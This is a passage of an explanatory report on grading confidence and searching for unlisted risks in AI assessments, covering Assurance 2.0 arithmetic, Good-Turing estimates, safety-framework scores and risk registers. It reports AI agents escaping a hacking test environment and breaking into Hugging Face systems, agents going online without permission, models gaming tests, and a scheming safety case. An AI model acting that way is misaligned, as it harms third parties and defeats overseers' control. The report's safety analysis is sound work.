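If the clinic doesn't know how the ten claims are related, it can add up the doubts instead. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 10 × 5% = 50%, so the chance that all ten are true is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two claims are ever false together. It would be 95% if one common cause, such as a careless manager, made all ten false at once and the claims were otherwise all true.

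With the middle figure of 40% doubt and a claimed failure rate of 1%, the conservative bound is about 41%, however well the tests went.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI presented their method for building and checking such arguments. The method has three main stages.

In the first stage, the team breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Every step has a "side-claim" that states when the step is valid. For example, if the team uses a successful emergency drill to show that staff can shut a system down, the side-claim is that the drill resembled a real emergency.

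The team then looks for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the step between them. It must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Before accepting a doubt, the team must assess how likely and how harmful a mistake would be. It must also consider small doubts together, since ten minor warnings from an automatic checker may be tolerable when a hundred are not.

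*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the goal "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. The team may attach probabilities to the argument only after it passes these checks. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can express confidence, so the probability supplements the other checks.

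### A trial on cyber misuse

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published template for arguing that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies partly on monitoring. The paper expands this part into a claim that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, then assigns invented probabilities to the parts of that claim.

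| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The company updates its safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh figure, 0.8, is for the side-claim that no time passes between the steps. Multiplying everything gives

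0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the method that adds doubts guarantees nothing, and the confidence is 0. (Barrett and colleagues write that this method also assumes independent claims, but it holds whether or not they are independent.)

They then worked backwards. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3%, whichever method one uses:

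0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927 and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

A full safety case would contain much more than this fragment, so it would need even higher figures. For the last row of the table, 99.3% would mean that executives fail to switch off a profitable product in time less than once in every 140 emergencies, and no company has a record of 140 such emergencies.

Barrett and colleagues found this kind of forecast particularly hard to quantify. The claims also depend on one another, because the same people and budget may support both the monitoring and the shutdown. Accepting a doubt about monitoring is circular, because it requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can foresee. Assurance 2.0 provides no procedure for making that estimate and no threshold for how much confidence is enough.

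The arithmetic also penalises careful work, because a team that states an assumption others left out must multiply by another figure below 1, which lowers its overall confidence. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the correction is another subjective judgement.

Barrett and colleagues lacked human experts, so they tried getting probabilities from a language model. They assigned 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini to 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise its own over up to five rounds. The researchers report that the panel was better calibrated on 100 past forecasting questions than the human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus.

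The panel's calibration is only weak evidence of forecasting skill. The panel tended to avoid extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who answers every question with the average rate can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. When the panel judged eight objections to the cyber template, it rated seven between 62% and 73% likely to hold, a range too narrow to help much in choosing between them. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model probably share most of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

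They still recommend methods like Assurance 2.0, because looking for gaps improves the argument even if the final number is unusable. They also recommend outside reviewers whose job is to find objections, and standard guidelines for assessing confidence. For future work, they suggest stating the probability in the claim itself. For example, "the chance of cyber harm above a stated sum is at most Z%" is easier to support than "the system poses no unacceptable risk", and the team can redesign the system to meet that limit.

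### Choosing the right sum

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as general methods. Both methods make confidence fall steadily as the argument grows, whatever its structure. They now argue that the right formula depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Their example has three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

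| How the claims are related | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each depends on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.80) | 86.5% |
| Each independently addresses the same worry | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

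In the third row, 89% is the confidence in the second claim if the first is true, and 95% is the confidence in the third if the first two are true.

The last row shows why different kinds of evidence are valuable. If testing leaves 5% doubt about a program and an independent analysis of its code leaves 10%, the conclusion fails only if both are wrong, so the doubt falls to 0.5%. But someone must also justify the assumption that they are independent. If the team is only 90% sure of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90%, which gives an overall confidence of just under 90%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the result is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

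They still multiply for the seven-day claim, because each step depends on the one before. Their result is higher than Barrett and colleagues' (21.8% versus 17%) only because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

The new method is an improvement, but it also makes it easier for an optimistic team to reach a high overall confidence. The same three confidences can yield anything from 55% to 99.7% depending on the formula, so a reviewer should question the choice of formula before any of the inputs.

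### Are the numbers meaningful?

In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. Supporters had mostly illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases.

Graydon and Holloway also showed that some of the methods gave implausible results. In one example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In another, a method averaged the confidence in two claims, 95% and 50%, and got 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each at 95%, raised the average to 90.9%, although there was no new evidence.

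Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would multiply by the confidence in the list of hazards, so low confidence in the list would lower confidence in the conclusion. They call the splitting example contrived, because each smaller part should have less evidence behind it and therefore a lower confidence. They add that Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with such a weak claim before anyone calculated anything. These answers are reasonable, but they move the problem to that earlier check, where people must still decide whether a claim is good enough to count as true. The final number doesn't show how well they decided.

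Practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantitative methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that use probabilities to show how claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could supply useful figures.

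Words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where managers trusted numerical risk estimates that took too little account of what nobody knew, while engineers were seriously worried about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold.

The two sides are closer than they may seem. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby gave little weight to the absolute figures from their earlier method and recommended using the method to compare arguments and find weak points. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic. It predicts that teams will often address the doubts one by one and then describe their confidence in words, such as "adequate".

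*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument depends on the model's poor results in tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation.

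The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered with five verbal categories rather than a ratio of probabilities, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped and the main dispute was about whether the tests reflected real use. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about deployment.

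They did not assess overall confidence because serious objections were still open. One objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the harm required no stealth. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also found that an example case for a company called RobotCorp was too immature to give figures for confidence or residual doubt.

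A probability for a claim of this kind is therefore not a measurement, even when it is given to a decimal place. The arithmetic is more trustworthy when it shows that a safety case is weaker than it seemed. If a case needs ten claims to be true and its own authors are only 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent. Claiming "high confidence" in the whole case therefore requires an explanation of why the doubts overlap. A reader can see this problem without accepting the 95% figure.

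### Alternatives to a single number

Suppose the clinic wants to record its confidence that the assistant misses no more than 7% of real emergencies described in Polish. It could do so in several ways.

| Form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Single probability | 80% |
| Interval | 60% to 90% |
| Belief function | 60% for, 10% against, 30% uncommitted |
| Objections | Three of five answered. Open: patients' spelling, and emergencies spread over several messages |

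Reporting an interval is more honest than reporting a single probability when assessors disagree or don't know how claims are related. But intervals widen quickly when combined. If the clinic can say only that its confidence in each of ten necessary claims is between 90% and 99%, its confidence that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

Belief functions come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted. An ordinary probability of 60% for a claim means 40% against it, but a belief function can assign 60% for the claim and only 10% against it, leaving 30% uncommitted. The 60% is called the "belief" in the claim, and the 90% that the evidence does not contradict is called its "plausibility". An assessor with no evidence can leave all 100% uncommitted, which matches the "unknown" grade better than a probability of 50% would.

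Combining belief functions is riskier. Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs from independent sources, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up the rest to 100%. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that misspellings cause the misses and gives 1% to messages being cut off. Another is 99% sure that dictation causes them and also gives 1% to messages being cut off. The rule assigns 100% to messages being cut off, which both doctors consider very unlikely, because it is the only explanation they share.

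Researchers have proposed many replacement rules. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory plausible for weighing evidence but unsuited to the reasoning that follows, while Barrett and colleagues value it for separating uncertainty from disbelief. A small clinic could reasonably use the three-way split to record a judgement without applying the combination rules.

Listing objections doesn't require assigning probabilities. Diemert and colleagues describe a way to score the list, called "Baconian probability", which gives the number of objections answered out of the number raised. Here the score is 3|5, meaning three of the five objections have been answered. The score doesn't measure how serious the objections are. If a reviewer raises five more trivial objections and answers them all, the score becomes 8|10, although the same two objections are still unanswered.

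The list is more useful than its score because staff can use it to decide what to do next. In this case, they could misspell some of the nurse's messages and split others into parts.

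## Searching for risks nobody has listed

Misspelling the nurse's messages would test a concern that someone has already raised. An assessor has no evidence to grade for a failure nobody has thought of, but can still grade the search for new failures.

Suppose two clinics both write "no further risks identified" in their reports, after very different searches.

| Question | First clinic | Second clinic |
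|---|---|---|
| Who looked? | The manager who bought the assistant | Two nurses, a receptionist and a hired tester |
| For how long? | An hour | Three weeks |
| With what access? | The supplier's brochure | The assistant's instructions, its logs and a copy to experiment on |
| By which methods? | Thinking about it | Four different ones |
| Were new kinds of failure still appearing? | Nobody kept count | Two in the last week, down from eleven in the first |

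The first clinic's sentence means almost nothing. The second clinic's is decent evidence, although the two late discoveries suggest that a fourth week would have turned up more.

### Five ways of looking

Structured hazard analysis can begin before the system runs. The team draws every step that a message passes through and asks what would happen if each step failed, came late, happened twice or involved the wrong person. Asking the "wrong person" question about the assistant's replies reveals that it could quote one patient's symptoms to another, which the clinic's audit would have missed. Security teams use a looser version with four questions, which Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* recommends for AI agents: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The method can find harms too rare to turn up in any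 sample. But it covers only the system that the team has drawn, so the team will miss risks from the care home's shared account if the drawing leaves it out.

In open-ended adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system fail in any way they can, and use each surprise to decide what to try next. The results depend on the testers' imagination, skill and time. A session of a few hours can't reveal slow harms, such as those that arise when nurses gradually stop checking a folder.

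Testing by two teams that do not talk to each other can help estimate how many types of failure testers have missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 types and the second finds nine, including six of the first team's 12. The second team has found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the types that exist, there are about 18, and the two teams together have found 15. The real total is probably higher, because both teams will find the easy failures first.

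Reviewing incidents elsewhere means collecting the failures of similar systems and asking whether each could happen at the clinic. This takes little work and brings in experience that the clinic could never gather alone. But it only covers failures that somebody noticed and was willing to publish, and for a new type of system there are few similar ones to review.

A limited release with monitoring exposes the system to messages that no tester would think to write, and it can also serve as a safeguard when confidence is low. Its main weakness is that a small release can miss rare failures. A failure that affects one message in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 messages. Monitoring software also records only what someone has set it to record, so staff need to read some ordinary conversations as well as the ones it flags.

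Reports from users and staff can reveal failures that aren't flagged in any log. For example, a receptionist may notice that callers have started to apologise for "bothering the computer". But patients can't report a misfiling they don't know about, and employees who expect blame will keep quiet. A fall in reports may mean that the system has improved or that people have given up reporting.

Spending more time on one method uncovers few of the risks that method tends to miss. A clinic that has done a month of red teaming would probably learn more from an afternoon talking with its receptionists than from another week of red teaming.

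### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the clinic's testers read 3,000 messages, drawn at random from the three-month trial, and record 60 failures. They sort these into 20 types. Booking errors account for 21 of the failures, while nine types appear only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is then about

9 / 60 = 15%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses one of the 60 failures, picked at random, as a stand-in for the next failure. The picked failure's type is missing from the other 59 only if it is one of the nine failures whose type appeared once, and the chance of picking one of those is nine in 60.

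Dividing 9 by the 3,000 messages, instead of by the number of failures, gives a 0.3% chance that the next message will fail in a new way. At 4,000 messages a month, the clinic should expect about a dozen such failures, some of them repeats of one another.

A related formula from ecology, Chao's lower bound, estimates how many types are missing. If four types appeared exactly twice, it gives

9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 10,

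so the clinic has probably found no more than two thirds of the types that exist.

Sixty failures are a small sample, so the 15% estimate is imprecise. With four types seen twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 28%. If every type had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be 0%, but that would not prove that the list is complete.

The result also depends on how the testers define a type of failure. If they treat every failure as unique, the estimate is 60 / 60, or 100%, however long they continue testing. If they sort every failure into either "wrong folder" or "wrong reply", it drops to zero. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. The clinic should choose its definition before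 counting.

Software testers often have no failures to count when they use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer may run for a week without exposing a security flaw, and some researchers have argued that even a year of this would justify no confidence. Böhme (2018) replied in *STADS* that testers can instead count kinds of program behaviour, as ecologists count species in a rainforest. While new kinds keep appearing, there is still room for an undiscovered flaw, but once they have become extremely rare, this fuzzer's next input is extremely unlikely to expose one. An attacker may still find a flaw by trying inputs that the fuzzer does not.

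The clinic could count kinds of message in the same way. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to conditions that a system has encountered too few times for anyone to rely on its performance. If a test included only one dictated message, for example, the clinic would know hardly more about how the system handles dictation than if the test had included none.

### Deciding when to stop

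Testers who re-estimate the chance of a new type of failure every evening, and stop as soon as it looks low enough, will tend to stop after a lucky run. Li and colleagues designed a method that allows for this. It works like a series of bets that the chance is below a chosen limit.

In a simplified version with a limit of 10% per session, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar. Each session without a new type of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the bet is fair:

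(0.9 × 1.05) + (0.1 × 0.55) = 1.

If the chance is higher, the gambler loses money on average. Anyone making fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Testers can therefore check the total as often as they like and stop when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of having stopped too early. Reaching $20 takes 62 sessions if no new type of failure appears, and each new type costs the gambler about 12 sessions' winnings. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting dates, because new failures are common at first and would ruin a gambler who began on day one.

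Li and colleagues tried this method on records of real programmers working with AI coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and software grouped them into 538 types. At first, the chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure was about 15%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%. That is a lot of sessions for a modest result, since up to one session in ten might still fail in a way nobody had seen.

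The method can also use a cheap but imperfect AI judge, with more reliable checks on a sample of its verdicts. This cut reliable checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. That would be a good trade for a clinic where nurses' time is scarcer than messages.

### What targeted testing can still show

These calculations assume that testers draw cases at random from normal use, but red teamers deliberately look where they expect problems, and one success influences what they try next. Repeatedly exploiting the same weakness produces more repeats and lowers the estimate, while moving on after each discovery produces more types seen only once and raises it.

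If testers chose the cases by a known rule, they can correct for it. Suppose they made dictated messages half of their 3,000, although only 10% of patients dictate. Each dictated message then gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each typed one a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If six of the nine types seen once came from dictated messages and three from typed ones, the chance of a new type per message is

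((6 × 0.2) + (3 × 1.8)) / 3,000 = 0.22%,

rather than 0.3%. Li and colleagues use the same weighting, and they require that the ratio between normal use and the test be known and limited. Nobody can supply that ratio for an attack that a red teamer invented over lunch.

Without the correction, 15% means only that if the same testers carry on in the same way, roughly one in seven of the next failures they find will be new to them. A high figure is a reliable sign that the search is unfinished. A low figure may mean only that the testers have run out of ideas, but it is much more convincing if a new team with a different background also finds little.

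Some evidence suggests that the estimate still works when the search adapts as it goes. Böhme tested it on six programs with a fuzzer that favours inputs similar to those that have already produced new behaviour. Over a total of 8.2 months of running time, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued. A fuzzer's search is more regular than a person's, though, so this is only weak evidence that the estimate would work for red teams.

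The clinic could call its search good if people independent of the supplier had used at least three of the five methods, had applied at least one of them to real use, and were now rarely finding new types with any of them. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but an outsider could check whether the clinic had met them.

### How developers score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an indicator in July 2025 that rated five AI companies on identifying unknown risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 0%, and OpenAI scored 3%. A company's own search counted for 70% of the score, divided between its method (including resources, time and access to the model) and the searchers' expertise. Searches by outsiders made up the other 30%, with roughly equal weight on expertise, on resources and access, and on a promise not to interfere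 with the findings. OpenAI's 3% came from two marks of 10%, one for the expertise of its own searchers and one for the resources it gave outsiders:

(0.70 × 0.30 × 10%) + (0.30 × 0.33 × 10%) ≈ 3%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. To score well on unknown risks, a policy had to commit the company to searching for them before release, using both its own staff and outsiders. It also had to explain why their time, access and expertise were adequate. A score of 0% means the policy does not mention the subject, and 10% means it barely does. Two related criteria cover other ways of finding unlisted risks.

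| What the policy should describe | Scores |
|---|---|
| A search for unknown risks before release | Amazon 10%; G42 and NVIDIA 7%; the other nine 0% |
| Watching for new risks after release | Meta 75%; the others 0% to 25% |
| A culture in which staff speak up | Anthropic and G42 90%; Microsoft and xAI 75%; the others 0% to 10% |

The two sets of scores for unknown risks agree, but their criteria are so similar that they hardly count as independent. Both are based on what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it because it did not commit in its policy to continuing the practice. The assessors checked whether a commitment was present but did not assess how well it would work, and they had to use judgement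 to choose a score. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's policy. Some policies have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

The scores are therefore good evidence that an outsider could not have graded any of the twelve companies' searches for unknown risks from the policies alone, but they do little to show that the companies do not search.

### An incident in 2026

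In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for help with the test. Whether anyone had listed this hazard beforehand depends on how precisely one describes it.

People had already listed this risk in broad terms. Security specialists use "excessive agency" for software agents that have more access than their task requires. ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* quotes an executive as saying that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in a public ranking of AI application risks in 2026. METR had also documented models cheating on tests in 2025, though Infosecurity Magazine points out that such cheating had mostly stayed within the organisation concerned.

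People inside OpenAI also knew some of the details. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission and communicating through an improvised message board. About a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on duty investigated and decided that the evaluation could continue.

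Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's internal list of risks, so they can't tell whether it included agents attacking another company to do well on a test. The component risks, at least, were known. A hazard analysis that combined two of them, by examining what an agent that cheats would do if its isolation failed, might well have added this risk to the list. A rule to reopen the search after any new kind of boundary crossing might also have helped, because the May observations would then have counted as a sign that the list was incomplete. Routinely sharing incidents between companies might have helped too. Axios notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

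The early signals are easier to recognize in hindsight. Monitoring tools raise many false alarms, and nobody has published how many other alerts the staff correctly dismissed that month. Still, OpenAI concluded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

An investigation after an incident is also a search, and the same questions apply to it. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to assess how the agents had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis can support strong conclusions about that week, but not about what a similar search of May and June would have found. For those months, the public depends mainly on the company's own report.

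### Can "unknown" justify anything?

No search can prove that a list of risks is complete. Someone who wants to block a system can therefore always cite risks that nobody has thought of, and no amount of testing can rule them out. The same objection applies equally to every alternative, including going back to the receptionists.

That is a fair objection to treating the word "unknown" as a reason in itself. It is weaker against requirements for the search, because other people can check who searched, what they had access to and how often they were still finding something new. A regulator who asks for two independent teams, and for 95% confidence that fewer than one message in 100 will fail in a new way, gives the supplier a task it can finish, whereas saying "there may be unknown risks" doesn't ask for anything specific. A long and varied search that has stopped finding anything new is also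 a reason to relax a precaution.

Thin evidence can also be an excuse for doing too little. Cohere, one of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues, left risks from autonomous AI out of its policy on the grounds that research on them was methodologically immature. Immature research is a reason to grade a risk as uncertain or unknown, and perhaps to look harder, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

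The reply is weakest where the possible harm is extreme. The Good-Turing estimate counts a misplaced appointment and a death each as one failure. Li and colleagues concede that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Someone worried about such an event can reasonably stay worried even after a good search. To reassure that person, the clinic would have to restrict what the assistant can do, so that even a failure nobody has imagined could cause only limited harm.

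## Recording and reporting the grade

The staff who tested the clinic's assistant know how weak some of their evidence is, but the manager who decides next year whether to keep the assistant may know only what they wrote in the risk register. Wilson and colleagues describe the strength of knowledge as mainly a tool for people like her, who took no part in the assessment but must decide whether to gather more data, spend money or change a plan. The word "uncertain" won't help her much unless she also knows why the staff chose it and what would change their minds.

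### A complete entry

These are the clinic's entries for its four risks. The first three apply only to the model that ran during the three-month trial.

| | Booking errors | Missed emergencies in Polish | Nurses checking less | Next model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The assistant puts a request on the wrong list, and the patient waits a day | The assistant files an emergency as routine, and nobody reads it until the next day | Nurses come to trust the assistant and stop looking through the routine folder | The supplier replaces the model, and the new one sorts messages differently |
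| Severity | Minor | Severe | Severe | Not yet rateable |
| Likelihood | 0.6% to 0.9% of requests | 1% to 6% of emergencies in Polish | 5% to 60% of checks skipped, a year from now | Not estimated |
| Grade | Known | Partly known | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Reason | 84 errors in 12,000 requests during normal work, with a clear cause | 6 misses in 200 tests; assessors roughly agree | No count; nurses' accounts conflict; assessors disagree | No test, and no information from the supplier |
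| Main gap | None that matters now | One nurse wrote every test in correct Polish | Nobody logs how often nurses open the folder | The clinic has no access to the new model |
| What would change the grade | A new model or a new booking form | Results from real patients' messages | Three months of logs | A trial on the clinic's own messages |
| Review | 1 September, or at the update | 1 June, or at the update | 1 April | Before the new model goes live |

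A full entry should include how each likelihood range was obtained, because the methods differ. The ranges for booking errors and for Polish are 95% intervals around a count, so they cover only chance variation. The range for the nurses runs from one assessor's guess to the other's.

The grade and the likelihood need separate rows because one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a hospital with many Polish patients shares 300 real emergencies with the clinic, and the assistant misses 45 of them. The likelihood rises to about 15%, but the grade may improve because the main gap in the evidence was a lack of real messages. If the form had only one box for both, staff would have to record this as either an improvement or a setback.

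Most of the review dates come with an event that would bring the review forward, because the supplier could change the model the week after a review.

The entry for the update has "not estimated" in place of a number. Staff shouldn't leave that cell empty, because a spreadsheet treats an empty cell as zero when it multiplies. The risk the clinic knows least about would then fall to the bottom of a list sorted by score.

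Unidentified risks cannot have their own entries in the register, but it can include a short note on the search for them, with the names of the people who searched, the methods they used and the date they last found a new kind of failure.

### Scores that leave out the evidence

Many registers rank risks by a single score. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a current example, written for people who design, buy or run AI systems in the public sector. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For likelihood, the bands are:

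| Score | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Below 5% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5–20% |
| 3 | Possible | 20–50% |
| 4 | Likely | 50–80% |
| 5 | Almost certain | Above 80% |

The guidance acknowledges that AI projects have little historical data, and it recommends combining past records, tests of the model, expert judgement and experiments. But it does not ask teams to rate the quality of their evidence, so a risk score based on a guess can look the same as one based on counted incidents. A department can fix this by adding a column for evidence quality to its own risk register, which the UK government lets it use as long as the register tracks the risks, their owners and the actions taken.

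A more basic problem is that the bands have no time period, and the choice of period can change the score. Suppose the clinic receives about one emergency in Polish a month and uses the measured miss rate of 3%. In any one month the chance of a miss is then about 3%, which scores 1. Over a year it is

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%,

which scores 3. Booking errors happen every week, so they score 5 either way. With an impact of 5 for a possible death and 2 for a wasted day, the monthly scores are 10 for booking errors and 5 for missed emergencies. The annual scores are 10 and 15. The ranking has reversed, although nobody has learned anything new about the assistant.

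The lowest band is also very wide. A 4% chance of a death and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. The toolkit's impact table covers things like money, delays and complaints, but has no level for injury or death. Judged by delay alone, a 20-hour wait for a repeat prescription and a 20-hour wait with chest pain would both count as "major". The clinic would have to write its own scale for physical harm.

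### Why the grade should not be multiplied in

Once a register has a column for the grade, someone will want to include the grade in the score. The clinic might, for example, multiply each monthly score by 1 if the risk is known, 2 if it is partly known, 3 if it is uncertain and 4 if it is unknown.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood in a month | Grade | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking errors | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
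| Missed emergencies in Polish | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The two risks both score ten but call for different actions. The clinic already understands booking errors well, so it can redesign the form or accept about 28 errors a month. A missed emergency could kill someone, and the 3% estimate may be wrong because the nurse's Polish is too good. The clinic needs a better test for missed emergencies, and perhaps a nurse to read the Polish messages until it has one.

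Multiplying can also lower the score when the risk hasn't changed. If better evidence confirmed the 3% and explained the misses, the grade would improve to "known" and the combined score would fall from 10 to 5, but patients would be no safer. Some organisations might prefer to discount risks with poor evidence instead, but then the easiest way to get a low score is never to run a test. Nobody can say why an uncertain risk should count for exactly three times as much as a known one.

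The idea meets a real need, because a manager with 40 entries has to decide which to handle first. But the likelihood range is a better way to let doubt affect the order. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, a cautious assessor can use the upper bound of a harm's probability, while someone who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower one. For the Polish messages, the two ends of the interval (1.1% and 6.4%) give annual chances of about 12% and 55%, and therefore scores of 10 and 20.

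Which end of the interval to use is a policy decision, so the register should state the choice. Multiplying by the grade as well would count some of the same doubt twice. But the upper end doesn't replace the grade, because this interval doesn't account for the way frightened patients write.

### Two international assessments

The two broadest international assessments of AI published in 2026 describe the evidence mostly in prose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence uneven in the introduction to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had guidance from more than 100 experts. They describe it as robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but consisting of modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. Each section lists gaps in the evidence, but the findings in the executive summary have no confidence grades, so readers have to infer the strength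 of the evidence from the wording.

This works well for some findings. Bengio and colleagues write that harm from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. A reader could translate that into "partly known" fairly easily.

It works less well for loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The summary says without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities for this. The next sentence warns that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, which could hide dangerous capabilities. That warning weakens some of the evidence one would want for the first claim, but the writers leave readers to make the connection. If they had graded the finding, they would have had to decide how much the problem matters. The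 evidence also dates from before December 2025, so the finding predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

News coverage shortens such findings further. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened by calling AI's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain". That describes the forecasts fairly, but a hurried reader might apply it to the scams as well.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, does not grade its findings either. As a partial substitute, the panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including effects on jobs and the malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state groups. It also states that its members broadly agree with the report, though none has to endorse every point. Under the IPCC's system, authors rate agreement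 for each finding, but the panel's statement covers the whole report, so nobody outside the panel can tell which points its 40 members disputed.

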